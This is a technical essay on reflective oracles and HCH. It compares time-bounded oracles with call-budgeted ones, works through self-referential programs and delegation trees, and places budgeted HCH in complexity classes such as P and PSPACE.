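Demski made the narrower claim that reflective oracles are too powerful to represent a realistic HCH, and he was right. If a billion copies each worked for an hour and checked one string every second, they would check 3.6 trillion strings out of 10^2,000,000, so they would have almost no chance of finding a long proof by going through the list. They would have to look for useful lemmas, notice which approaches were failing and decide where to spend the remaining time. An unlimited oracle would make these choices unnecessary, but a system trained to imitate HCH would still face them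 because it too can do only a finite amount of work.

### Agents that reason about each other

Fallenstein and colleagues used their oracle for a different purpose, for which its power is an advantage. Much of economics and statistics starts from a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who may not know which possible world they are in but can deduce the consequences of each of their actions in each world. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that no real agent is like this, but regard it as a first approximation that is easy to analyse. A halting oracle would not be enough to build such agents. It can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use a halting oracle themselves, so two agents with halting oracles could not always predict each other.

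An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions with one query. Suppose action 0 pays $20, which the agent values at 1, and action 1 pays $15, which it values at 0.75. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below the threshold of 1/2, so the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0. The same method works even if the payoffs depend on other agents making their own queries, and however long the consequences take to compute.

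Leike and colleagues apply the oracle to agents that must learn how the others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. To meet it, we need a set of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the set they face. Small sets of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be in the set.

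The set of all strategies that programs can compute with one shared reflective oracle solves this problem, and it includes every computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that the earlier work had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. They state and prove one, and show that the players don't need to know that their opponents are also Bayesian.

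If the players don't know what game they are in, Bayesian reasoning may not be enough. A player who starts out convinced that any unfamiliar action leads to permanent ruin will never try one, so they will never learn otherwise. Both papers avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts on it for a while, then picks again. With a limit-computable oracle, these strategies are limit-computable too.

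An oracle can also help a predictor learn a rule that covers only part of its data. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Standard Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, can fail to learn this rule. A predictor with a reflective oracle can consider a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and matches the predictor's own predictions on odd bits. The predictor and this hypothesis differ only on the even bits, and the predictor can do worse than the hypothesis by only a limited amount in total, so it must eventually learn the rule.

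*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents who treat themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Their prior covers all computable universes and favours those with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two very different agents, so each agent expects others like itself to behave as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can cooperate because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do, whereas in classical game theory the rational choice is to defect. The oracle lets each agent consider universes that contain agents of the same kind, so their predictions of each other can be consistent at any level of "I predict that you predict".

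Wyeth and colleagues are more cautious about applying the theory to people. People have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But the theory requires everyone to use the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. HCH meets this requirement by definition, because every copy of Hugh has the same machine. The problem with modelling Hugh with an unlimited oracle is that it overstates how much work he and his copies can do.

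## Limiting the time of each call

Hugh has an hour to answer, and he has to pass any further work to his machine as questions. The time he spends writing those questions counts toward his hour, but the time the copies spend answering them doesn't.

We put a program under the same restriction by replacing the hour with a number of steps, L. A program that simulates Hugh must finish within L steps, including the steps it takes to write its queries. Limiting Hugh isn't enough, as his proof search showed, so we also need a rule for which programs the oracle has to be right about.

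### Why a limit that can grow fails

A program runs in polynomial time if, for an input of size n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. In *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a researcher who posts as Diffractor began by looking for an oracle that is right about every polynomial-time program.

The obvious rule is to attach a number n to each query and limit the program to a running time polynomial in n. The oracle then has to be right about what the program outputs in that time. Not finishing counts as a separate outcome.

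Diffractor shows that programs can get around this rule by calling the oracle repeatedly. Let A be an ordinary program that stops after an enormous number of steps. Diffractor's example is the BB(6) machine, which runs longer than any other six-state Turing machine that eventually stops. Suppose we want to know whether A outputs 1. A second program, Em(A), receives a number n and does the following:

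1. It simulates A for n steps.
2. If A stops in that time, it outputs whatever A output.
3. If A doesn't stop, it asks the oracle whether Em(A) outputs 1 when it receives the number 2^n, and outputs the reply.

Simulating n steps takes time proportional to n log n. Writing down 2^n takes time proportional to n, because in binary it is a 1 followed by n zeros. Em(A) therefore runs in polynomial time whatever number it receives, and the oracle has to be right about it every time.

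If the first program receives 10, it simulates ten steps of A and queries the oracle about the program with 1,024. That program simulates 1,024 steps and queries the oracle about 2^1024, which is about 1.8 × 10^308. One more call reaches a number with more than 10^307 digits. Hugh's search for a proof of up to a million symbols would take far fewer steps than that number, so he could get its result by asking about a program that starts with 10.

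In human terms, each question would come with a note saying how many hours the copy may spend on it, and each copy could write any number on the notes it passed on. A copy with ten hours could write "1,024 hours" in a few seconds. The next copy would then have about six weeks, and could give the one after it far longer than the age of the universe. Every copy would stay within its own time limit, and Hugh would still get his reply at once.

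If Em(A) asked about n + 1 instead of 2^n, the chain would still reach any finite number of steps, but it would need many more calls. Any rule that lets the limit grow makes the oracle right about every ordinary program that stops. If A never stops, the chain doesn't either, and the oracle may answer either way, as the unlimited oracle could about a search that never ends.

### One limit for the whole chain

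Diffractor fixes this by preventing the limit from increasing along a chain of calls. The oracle has an increasing function f, which may be linear, polynomial or exponential. A program with the number n may ask only about programs whose number is n or less, and every program in a chain that starts with program n must keep both its running time and the length of its queries within f(n). A larger question can still start with a larger limit. Since Hugh and his copies have an hour whatever the question, we can use a single limit L for all of them.

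Em(A) can't escalate under this rule. If it receives 10, it can make a query about 10 again, but the next program simulates the same ten steps and makes the same query. To make progress, a program has to include the unfinished computation in its query, as Hugh might write down how far he has got and ask a copy to continue.

A time-bounded oracle with limit L is an oracle that meets a reflective oracle's two conditions on any query (M, p) for which M always stops within L steps, as does every program M queries the oracle about, every program those programs query it about, and so on. On such a query, the oracle answers 1 if P(M = 1) > p and 0 if P(M = 1) < p. Any answer is allowed if P(M = 1) = p.

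If M or any program further down the chain breaks the limit, the oracle may also answer however it likes.

A program may query the oracle about itself, or about another program that queries the oracle about the first. The liar, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about the liar, needs only enough time to write one query. It is the only program in its chain, so it stays within the limit if L is large enough, and the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/2, as before. A reflective oracle with a time limit therefore still needs random answers.

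A slow liar is a program that wastes L steps, then queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the reply. Because the program runs beyond the limit, the oracle may always answer 0, which would mean that the program is unlikely to output 1. If run to the end, however, the program would output 1 every time.

### Keeping a program within the limit

When a program exceeds the time limit, the oracle still returns 0 or 1, so the caller can't tell a reliable answer from an arbitrary one. Anyone who uses such an oracle therefore has to check beforehand that every program they ask about will finish in time.

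*Oracle Induction Proofs* makes this check for a method of learning from a bounded oracle. It calculates the running time of each program in the method, and the longest determines how strong the oracle has to be. When a program makes a query, its running time includes writing out the other program and the threshold, but not running the other program. Hugh's hour likewise includes the time he spends writing a query, but not the time it takes to run the program he asks about.

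Some of the method's programs are arbitrary strategies, which could run for any length of time. The proofs wrap each strategy in a filter that tracks its running time and oracle calls, and replaces its output if the strategy breaks the rules. The filtered program always finishes in time, so the oracle's answers about it must be correct, although nobody knows in advance whether the strategy itself will finish.

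Hugh needs no such filter, because his simulation ends after an hour and whatever he has written by then is his answer. In Demski's model he asks only about simulations of himself, so if L is large enough for one of these programs, every program in the chain finishes within the limit. L has to allow time for writing the queries as well as simulating the hour. Each query contains the code of the whole simulation, so a program that makes 50 queries has to write that code 50 times.

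The time limit also rules out exact sampling, which has no fixed maximum number of rounds. Finer thresholds take longer to write, since a multiple of 1/1,024 can need ten binary digits. The sampled replies in the time-bounded model can therefore differ slightly from what Hugh's copy would say.

### Proving that such an oracle exists

Diffractor argues in a single sentence that the oracle exists. There are only finitely many queries up to a given length, so a chain of calls either stays within a finite set of programs that all call each other, for which an equilibrium exists, or reaches a program that breaks the limit, in which case the oracle can give any answer about that program. One commenter thought the proof wasn't rigorous but expected it to work. Another found the argument hard to follow and asked for formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

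The oracle's answers can affect whether a program stays within the limit. Suppose a program M makes a query, stops at once if the answer is 0, and runs forever if it is 1. We can't say whether M belongs in the finite set until we know the answer, but we need the set before we can find the equilibrium that supplies the answer. The finite theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues avoids this circularity by requiring that, whatever the oracle answers, the programs in the set query the oracle only about members of the set and make at most B calls each.

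We can meet this requirement by changing the programs slightly. The following construction is derived from their theorem but isn't in Diffractor's post.

1. List every string of up to L binary digits. Each stands for a query (M, p). If a string doesn't encode a query, let it stand for one about a program that immediately outputs 0.
2. Replace each program M with a version M′ that runs M for at most L steps. If M hasn't stopped with an output of 0 or 1 by then, M′ outputs 0.
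3. Fix the oracle's answer to every query of more than L digits at 0.
4. When M′ makes a shorter query about another program N, give it the oracle's answer about N′.

The list is finite, and programs can make only the queries on it, apart from the long ones that always get 0. A program can make at most L calls in L steps. So the finite theorem applies with B = L, and any Nash equilibrium of the resulting game gives correct answers about every M′.

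If M always stops within L steps, M′ does what M does, so the oracle's answer is also correct for M. Otherwise, the answer describes M′ instead of M, which the definition allows. Answering 0 to longer queries makes little difference, because a program that starts with a blank tape and writes one digit per step couldn't write such a query in time.

For L = 20, the list has 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 queries. Each needs one main player, 20 copy players and 20 auxiliary players, so the game has 2,097,151 × 41 = 85,983,191 players. Few programs can do anything interesting in 20 steps. Since writing a query takes time, no program could make 20 calls about different programs in that limit, but the theorem requires only an upper limit on the number of calls, so 20 can be an overestimate.

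The oracle from this construction is slightly better than the definition requires, because it is right about every program that stops in time, even one that queries the oracle about programs that don't. Suppose L is a million and A outputs 1 after 10^400 steps. Em(A) finishes in time when given 10 or 1,024. When it is given 2^1024, the construction stops it after a million steps and assigns it the output 0. The program given 1,024 relays this 0, and so does the program given 10. The oracle correctly reports that both output 0, but these outputs give no information about what A would do.

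### Computing the oracle

Diffractor describes these oracles as explicitly computable, and the construction shows why. A program that stops within L steps can make only a limited number of coin flips and calls, so it has finitely many possible runs. A computer can list them all and write the probability that the program outputs 1 as a formula in the oracle's unknown probabilities, such as 1 − x for the liar.

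The conditions on the oracle then become a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Alfred Tarski found a general procedure for deciding whether such a system has a solution. A computer can use it to find a solution to any precision, by repeatedly halving the range for each unknown and checking which half contains a solution. The finite theorem guarantees that a solution exists. If there are several, as with the self-confirming program, the computer can always keep the lower half when both halves contain one. A different rule could give a different but equally correct oracle.

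The proof that no program can compute an unlimited reflective oracle used a program D that calculates the oracle's answer about D and does the opposite. To contradict a time-bounded oracle, D would have to finish that calculation within L steps, because the oracle doesn't have to be right about D if it takes longer. The argument therefore proves only that no program can compute all the oracle's answers within the oracle's own time limit, and a computer with more time can still compute them.

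Leike and colleagues also cut programs off when they approximate the unlimited oracle, but they have to keep raising the cutoff, so a later stage can overturn an earlier choice. They have to leave the output of an unfinished run undecided, because the program might still produce one. A time-bounded oracle has a final stage, at L steps, where the construction can give every unfinished program an output of 0.

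The number of queries roughly doubles each time L increases by one. At L = 100, the game has about 5 × 10^32 players. At a million steps, there are about 2 × 10^301,030 queries, before counting any players. Keeping only queries about Hugh would shorten the list, but at eight binary digits per character, he could still be asked about 2^800 different 100-character questions. That is more than 10^240, and each question needs its own set of thresholds. So although the oracle is computable, it isn't a practical way to run HCH. Unlike an unlimited oracle, it does give the model a definite set of answers that a computer could in principle work out and check.

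### Long chains and loops

Limiting each program's running time does little to limit how many programs take part. Suppose a program receives a number written with 30 binary digits. If every digit is 1, it outputs 1. Otherwise it adds one to the number, queries the oracle about the same program with the new number, and outputs the answer. Each program does very little work, but a chain starting from zero makes 2^30 − 1 calls, more than a billion. Every extra digit doubles the length of the chain and adds only a little to each program's work.

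The oracle must answer correctly about every program in the chain. The last program outputs 1, so the oracle must answer 1 about it. The program before it then also outputs 1, and so on back to the first. People could form a chain like this by passing along a sheet of paper that says "add one and pass it on". If each copy took ten seconds, they would do about 340 years of work in total, and Hugh would hear the result at once.

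The chain works this well only because each program checks whether the next is more likely than not to output 1. If each program instead sampled its reply and returned no if still undecided after ten rounds, the probability of yes could fall by as much as 1/1,024 at each link. That hardly matters for one reply, but after a thousand links a certain yes could become an almost certain no. A program can preserve a certain answer by making one last query at the middle of the remaining range and returning the result, but smaller errors can still build up when the answer is uncertain.

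There are only 2^(L+1) − 1 queries of up to L digits, so only a chain that repeats a query can go on forever. Some loops are harmless, such as when Hugh flips a coin, says yes on heads and relays his machine's reply on tails. Each time round, a copy has an even chance of answering without asking anybody. Hugh's probability q of saying yes must satisfy q = 1/2 + q/2, so q = 1, apart from sampling error.

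If Hugh always relays the reply, no copy ever does that, and the time-bounded oracle leaves his answer as undetermined as the unlimited one did. A shorter time limit wouldn't help, because copying out a question and relaying the reply is among the quickest things Hugh can do with his machine. Any limit short enough to prevent this would also prevent him from asking useful questions of the same length.

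## Limiting the size of the call tree

Demski's second limit applies to the size of the whole tree, so each person has to divide a limited number of calls among their questions. Demski didn't say how to divide them, but Ought gives a rule in its taxonomy.

### Dividing a budget

A call budget is the largest number of calls that a question and all the sub-questions below it may use. Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to a human worker. With a budget of 1, one person answers unaided, and HCH is the limiting case in which n is unbounded. Anyone who asks a sub-question states how much of their own budget it may use. The reply includes a count of the calls used, and only that number is subtracted from the asker's budget. According to Ought, Christiano followed the same rule when he implemented ALBA, one of his proposals for building AI systems that do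 what people want.

Ought illustrates recursion with the problem 351 × 5019, which has 300 × 5019 as one of its sub-questions. Suppose Hugh receives 351 × 5019 with a budget of 12 calls, a number chosen only for illustration. His own work counts as one call, so he has 11 left for sub-questions. He splits the problem into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019.

Hugh allows five calls for 300 × 5019. The copy who receives the question uses one call by working on it, which leaves four. This copy asks for 3 × 5019 and allows two calls. The next copy answers 15,057 without help and returns the unused call. The first copy adds two zeros and replies 1,505,700. The question has used two calls, so Hugh has nine left instead of six. He handles 50 × 5019 similarly, through 5 × 5019, and the last copy answers 1 × 5019 directly.

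| Question | Calls allowed | Calls used | Reply | Hugh's remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's own work | – | 1 | – | 11 |
| 300 × 5019 | 5 | 2 | 1,505,700 | 9 |
| 50 × 5019 | 4 | 2 | 250,950 | 7 |
| 1 × 5019 | 1 | 1 | 5,019 | 6 |

Hugh adds the three replies and answers 1,761,669, with six of his 12 calls unspent.

The allowance protects Hugh from a copy that chooses a bad method. If the copy working on 300 × 5019 had tried to add up 5019 three hundred times, with a new copy for each addition, it would have run out of calls after four additions, and Hugh would have lost only five calls. The refund lets him set generous allowances without wasting unused calls.

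Hugh still has to guess how hard each question is. One cautious method is to allow one call, then two, then four, and keep doubling until a copy succeeds. If a question needs 100 calls, the allowances up to 64 fail and use at most 127 calls in total, and the next attempt succeeds after 100. Hugh therefore uses at most 227 calls, when 100 would have been enough had he known how many the question needed. Ought considers a setting that would avoid these restarts by keeping a copy's notes and sub-questions open for revision after the first answer. Its best guess is that each sub-question should start with a small share of the budget, which the asker can increase later, and that an increase should flag the old answer for review.

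Each person uses one call for their own work and can pass on only the calls they have left, so a sub-question's budget is always at least one smaller than the budget of the person who asks it. This prevents the kind of escalation that made the first attempt at a time limit fail.

### Limits on depth, branching and the total

A builder could also limit the number of people in any chain from the top of the tree to the bottom (its depth) or the number of questions each person may ask (its branching).

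A branching limit alone does not guarantee a finite tree. The Hugh who passes every question on unchanged satisfies even a limit of one question per person, but his chain never ends. A depth limit ends every chain, but the tree can still be extremely wide. If Hugh can write one question a minute for an hour, a tree with ten levels can contain about 10^16 people.

With both limits, the tree has a fixed maximum size. If each person may ask b questions and there are d levels, it contains at most 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) people. But every branch then has the same capacity, however hard its question is. If lemma A turns out to be trivial and lemma B very hard, the people working on B can't use the capacity left over from A.

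A limit on the total number of calls lets Hugh choose the shape of the tree. With a limit of 1,111,111,111 calls, he could fill a tree of ten levels in which everyone above the bottom asks ten questions. He could also fill 30 levels in which everyone above the bottom asks two, or use all the calls in a single chain. The counting program, which adds one to a 30-digit binary number and passes it on, needs a chain of 2^30 (1,073,741,824) programs. That fits within the total, but a limit of ten levels would stop the chain after ten programs.

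Ought also describes a method that uses only a chain. Each worker is told how many calls remain, makes some progress on the task, and leaves notes for the next worker to continue from. A budget of n calls therefore gives a tree with n levels and no branching. This suits a task in which each step depends on the one before, whereas a broad tree suits a task that divides into independent parts. With a total budget, Hugh can choose either shape or combine them, but he may choose badly.

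### Three million years of work

cousin_it, a reader of Christiano's 2016 post, found it hard to form any intuition about HCH without limits on resources. He proposed a specific case, in which each person has one day to think and may put ten questions to the next level, and there are ten levels in total. He then asked what the hardest problem was that Christiano could imagine this arrangement solving.

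The top level has one person, the second has ten, the third has 100, and the tenth has a billion. The ten levels together have 1,111,111,111 people, who each work for one day, for a total of about three million person-years.

Christiano answered that it depends on the human. He guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of starting without calculus and reaching general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

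cousin_it doubted this, since one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to explain the reasoning behind the guess, perhaps by describing a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. The thread contains no answer.

His doubt is serious, because three million person-years in a tree are very different from three million years of one person's thought. Nine-tenths of the people are at the bottom, where they work for a day without asking anyone else questions. Whatever they discover has to pass through nine other people to reach the top, each of whom has one day to write ten questions and understand ten replies. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 48 minutes for each question and its reply. If somebody near the bottom invented calculus, the people above would have to use it without having time to learn it properly.

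They might not need to learn it, since a person can apply a rule for finding a derivative without knowing why it works, and can ask a copy to check the result. But somebody must still notice that a problem about gravity calls for a new kind of geometry, and no one in the tree has studied either subject for more than a day. Christiano's guess also depends on pointers, which Demski's model lacks, so it gives little support to the claim that a budgeted version of weak HCH could do as much.

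Another reader, Richard_Kennaway, questioned whether the tree adds anything. He argued that if Hugh avoids endless chains by asking only smaller questions, a machine no faster than Hugh has no clear benefit, and a faster one only gives him the answer he would have reached alone, but sooner. The size of the tree is a fair reply. A single person could in principle do all 1,111,111,111 tasks one after another, but would need three million years, and would have to forget each task before starting the next to behave like a fresh copy.

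### The answer when the budget is empty

A person with a budget of 1 has no calls left to allocate. If they consult the machine anyway, it has to return a default that the designer chose in advance. In the multiplication example, suppose Hugh allowed only one call for 50 × 5019, and the copy tried to ask for 5 × 5019. If the default were the number 0, the copy would add a zero to it and reply 0, and Hugh would answer 1,510,719. He could not tell from the replies that one of them was wrong. A message such as "no budget left" would be a much better default, but an oracle that can return only 0 or 1 cannot return it.

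Demski did not formally define his oracle, but the following definition fits his description. A budgeted oracle receives queries of the form (M, p, k), where k is a budget, and M_k is the program M running with that budget. The budgets of the queries M_k makes in a run may total at most k − 1. The oracle answers 1 if P(M_k = 1) > p and 0 if P(M_k = 1) < p. If the two are equal, it follows a fixed rule, such as always answering 0. It returns the default if k is 0, or if M_k makes a query whose budget exceeds what M_k has left. As before, each program must also finish within a time limit.

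Each query to this oracle counts as using its full allowance of calls. The oracle's answer concerns a probability across all possible runs, and different runs may use different numbers of calls, so there is no single unused amount to give back. Giving back unused calls makes sense when the machine returns the reply of one particular copy, as in Ought's scheme.

Suppose Hugh is deterministic, so that the same question, budget and replies always lead him to do the same thing. His answer to every question is then unique once the default is fixed. The proof goes up one budget at a time:

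1. With a budget of 0, the answer is the default.
2. Assume that the answers and the numbers of calls used are settled for every question with a budget below n.
3. Give Hugh a question with a budget of n. His first sub-question and its allowance depend only on what he has received. The allowance is at most n − 1, so the reply and the refund are already settled.
4. These determine his second sub-question and its allowance, and so on until his hour ends and he answers.

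A budget rules out the multiple solutions that endless chains of calls allow. Because no answer depends on itself, the answers can be calculated from the bottom of the call tree up, without the fixed-point theorem, and the oracle never needs to answer at random.

### What a shrinking budget does to self-reference

A program can still query a budgeted oracle about its own code, but only with a smaller budget. The self-confirming program, which outputs whatever the oracle predicts it will output, therefore gets its answer from a version of itself with one fewer call. That version does the same, and so on until the last one, which receives the default. So the program outputs the default at every budget, whether the designer arbitrarily chose 0 or 1.

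The liar reverses the answer it gets from the level below, so its output keeps alternating however large the budget becomes. With a default of 0 and a budget of 1, it reverses the default and outputs 1. With a budget of 2, it reverses that 1 and outputs 0, and with a budget of 3, it outputs 1 again. With a default of 1, each of these outputs is reversed.

The table compares three habits Hugh might have, assuming that the default is no and that the machine gives each reply with the same probability as his copy would. In the third, he flips a coin, says yes on heads and relays the machine's reply on tails. The last column gives the probabilities that are consistent when no budget limits the tree, ignoring small sampling errors.

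| Hugh's habit | Probability of yes, budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 10 | No budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Contradicts the reply | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Yes on heads, relays on tails | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1,023/1,024 | 1 |

A larger budget helps only the third Hugh. Each extra call halves the influence of the default, so his answer approaches the same value whatever the default is. The first Hugh's answer depends entirely on the default, however large the budget is.

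The liar's outputs average 1/2 over many budgets, which is also its probability of outputting 1 with an ordinary reflective oracle. But averaging over budgets doesn't recover the reflective oracle's answers in general. For example, a liar that uses a threshold of 0.9 instead of 1/2 outputs 1 with probability 0.9 when it has a reflective oracle. With a budgeted oracle, it still alternates between 0 and 1, so its average is still 1/2.

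Ought hopes that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality. The alternation makes this impossible for the liar's question, because one more call always reverses the answer. If HCH is the limit of f(x, n) as n grows, it has no answer to this question. In the setting where askers can raise a budget later, the copies would revise their answer with every added call and never finish.

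For most useful questions, the default matters less. In Christiano's chess example, the person asks whether White can force a win. When it is White's turn, the answer is yes if any of the next positions gives a yes, and when it is Black's turn, the answer is yes if all of them do. If each side always has 30 legal moves, 837,931 calls are enough to examine two moves by each player. With a default of no, positions beyond the budget count as no, so a final yes is correct, but a final no may mean only that the search stopped too soon. With a default of yes, only a final no is certain to be correct. An answer that both defaults produce is therefore correct.

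This check relies on the assumption that changing a reply from no to yes never changes Hugh's answer from yes to no. It fails if Hugh asks two questions and says yes only when the replies differ. If both replies are defaults, he says no whether the default is yes or no, so the agreement doesn't show how he would answer given the real replies.

### Hugh may answer differently each time

A real person may not give the same answer every time, for example because of quantum uncertainty. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* models the human as a random function, in which a question determines the probability of each possible answer. The proof of uniqueness still works if Hugh is random in this way, provided the machine samples one copy's reply together with the number of calls that copy used. The default then determines only the probabilities of his answers.

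Randomness is a reason for Hugh to ask the same question more than once. The same post mentions taking several samples and accepting the majority answer, to stop one copy's error from spreading through a large computation. Repeating questions uses up the budget faster. If everyone in cousin_it's tree asked each of their ten questions three times, they would make 30 calls instead of ten, and a budget of 1,111,111,111 would cover seven full levels instead of ten.

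A budget also limits how an answer V can arise if everyone who reads V repeats it. The copies can no longer all get V from one another, so somebody has to write it first, unless the designer makes it the default. But V can still spread once it appears. If each of the billion people at the bottom of cousin_it's tree has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of writing V, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent, and V would then pass up the tree to the top. A larger budget makes this more likely, so uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

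### One name for two oracles

In the same post, Demski also described a method of learning in which a program consults other programs that can consult it in turn. A commenter objected that a bounded reflective oracle gives access only to machines that use smaller bounded oracles, so these programs could not consult each other as Demski described. The commenter was probably Christiano, since they mentioned HCH^P, Christiano's version of HCH with a predictor, as the kind of bounded version they normally think about. The only reply asked about the notation for HCH^P and did not address the objection.

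The objection is correct for a budgeted oracle. If program A has a budget of n, it can consult program B with a budget of at most n − 1, and B can consult A with at most n − 2. The second A is a different computation from the first, and having one fewer call can reverse a program's output, as it does for the liar.

The objection doesn't apply to Diffractor's definition of a time-bounded oracle, which the learning method uses, because its time limit need not shrink from one call to the next. Demski's description of a bounded reflective oracle adds the limit on call trees to this definition, but his description of learning relies on the self-reference that such a limit removes.

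Demski also remarked that a human who consults HCH is itself HCH. This holds for the time-bounded oracle, where Hugh and his copies have the same machine. But with a budget, adding a person at the top makes the tree slightly larger, which may change the answer.

| | Time-bounded oracle | Budgeted oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program consult itself? | Yes | Only with a smaller budget |
| Does every chain of calls end? | No | Yes |
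| Is there only one set of correct answers? | Not always | Yes, once the default and the rule for ties are fixed |
| Does the oracle need random answers? | Yes | No |
| What limits the total number of calls? | Nothing | The budget |

The two models are closer than the table suggests. Suppose a deterministic Hugh deals with a finite list of questions, uses his budget only to decide how to divide it, and gives every sub-question a larger budget as his own grows. If all the answers on the list eventually stop changing as the budget grows, the final answers satisfy the original definition of HCH, because Hugh would give them himself if he heard them from his machine. The budgeted model then selects one of the possible solutions, and which one depends on the default. If the answers never stop changing, as with the liar, the budgeted model doesn't select a solution.

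No definition can both allow full self-reference and limit the size of every tree, because a program that always consults an exact copy of itself starts an endless chain. Limiting the average size would be a compromise. The Hugh who says yes on heads and relays on tails starts a tree with an average of two people, so the limit would let him consult an exact copy of himself. It would still exclude the liar and the Hugh who always relays.

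The right oracle depends on which version of HCH we want to model. Christiano's original definition gives every copy the same machine and doesn't limit the number of copies, so the time-bounded oracle represents it more faithfully. The budgeted oracle is better for the realistic HCH that Demski wanted to model, because a realistic process can employ only a limited number of people, and someone near the bottom has to answer without help. A budget also makes every chain of calls end, which was Christiano's fallback against unforeseen answers.

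With a limit on calls, Hugh's machine no longer imitates him exactly, because it answers as he would if he had fewer calls. This makes no difference for the multiplication problem, since Hugh needs only six calls and gives the same answer with 12 as with 12 million. It matters when a question needs more calls than the limit allows, or when the answer depends on itself.

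## What the bounded models can compute

To compare limits on calls, we need to know how fast the number of calls grows as questions get longer. Complexity theory studies this kind of growth and sorts problems into classes by the time or memory a program needs to solve them.

### Five classes of problem

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of yes/no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. Let n be the length of the question. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it grows no faster than 2 raised to such a power. Five classes matter for HCH:

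- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every yes has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time.
- The decidable problems are those for which some program always stops with the right answer.

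The first four classes follow the standard definitions in *Rules with parameters in modal logic II* (2019). Each class on the list contains the ones above it. For example, EXP contains PSPACE because a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible contents, so a program that runs for more steps than that must repeat itself.

Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP and that EXP is smaller than the class of decidable problems, but not that P is smaller than PSPACE. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) leaves open whether programs can trade time for memory in a certain way, and a positive answer would prove that P is smaller than PSPACE. Most differences between neighbouring classes are likewise widely believed but unproven.

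To place HCH on this list, we replace Hugh with a deterministic program that runs in time polynomial in n, the length of the question at the top of the tree. Every question and reply below it must also stay within a fixed polynomial length in n. If each copy's limit depended on the length of its own question instead, each copy could give the next more time by asking it a longer question, as happened under the first attempt at a time limit.

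### Polynomially many calls

With a polynomial call budget, HCH can solve exactly the problems in P. A single program could do all the copies' work in polynomial time, because there are polynomially many copies and each works for polynomial time. If n² copies each work for n³ steps, the total is n⁵ steps. The copies save Hugh a great deal of time, but he could already solve the same problems alone.

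### Exponentially many calls

With an exponential budget, HCH can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The posts on HCH don't include this result or the one for polynomial budgets, but both follow from standard arguments.

Hugh can solve any problem in PSPACE with a relay, the method Christiano suggested for long computations. Each copy of Hugh carries out one step of a program that solves the problem, then asks the next copy for the result of the remaining steps. The program's memory fits in a question, and the program stops after at most exponentially many steps, so the budget covers the whole chain.

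Showing that Hugh can't do more is harder. A program that worked through the call tree in order would have to remember every copy still waiting for a reply, and there could be exponentially many. A program can use less memory if it instead checks a claimed answer through an imaginary game between a claimant and a checker.

Suppose the claimant says that Hugh answers yes, and that his tree contains N calls. Start at the top and keep moving to any sub-question that accounts for more than N/2 calls, until there isn't one. The claimant states the question that the copy at this point received, the reply that the copy gave, and the replies that the copy got from below. The checker then disputes one of three things:

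1. The copy's own work leads to that reply, given the replies from below.
2. A particular reply from below is correct.
3. Hugh answers yes, taking this copy's reply as given.

Whichever claim the checker disputes, the remaining dispute concerns at most half as many calls. In cousin_it's tree of 1,111,111,111 people, 30 rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to the work of a single person, which the checker can repeat. If Hugh does answer yes, the claimant can win by telling the truth. If he doesn't, every round includes at least one false claim, which the checker can dispute.

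A tree with exponentially many calls needs a game with only polynomially many rounds. A program can try every way of playing this game using polynomial memory, because it only has to remember the moves in the attempt it is currently trying. So every problem Hugh can solve with this budget is in PSPACE.

We can compare this result with Walter Ruzzo's 1980 theorem about alternating Turing machines. At some steps, these machines accept if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance; at others, all of them must. Ruzzo limited the size of the tree of steps that shows why the machine accepts. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) explains that such limits give complexity classes between those of nondeterministic machines, which need only one successful path, and those of unrestricted alternating machines.

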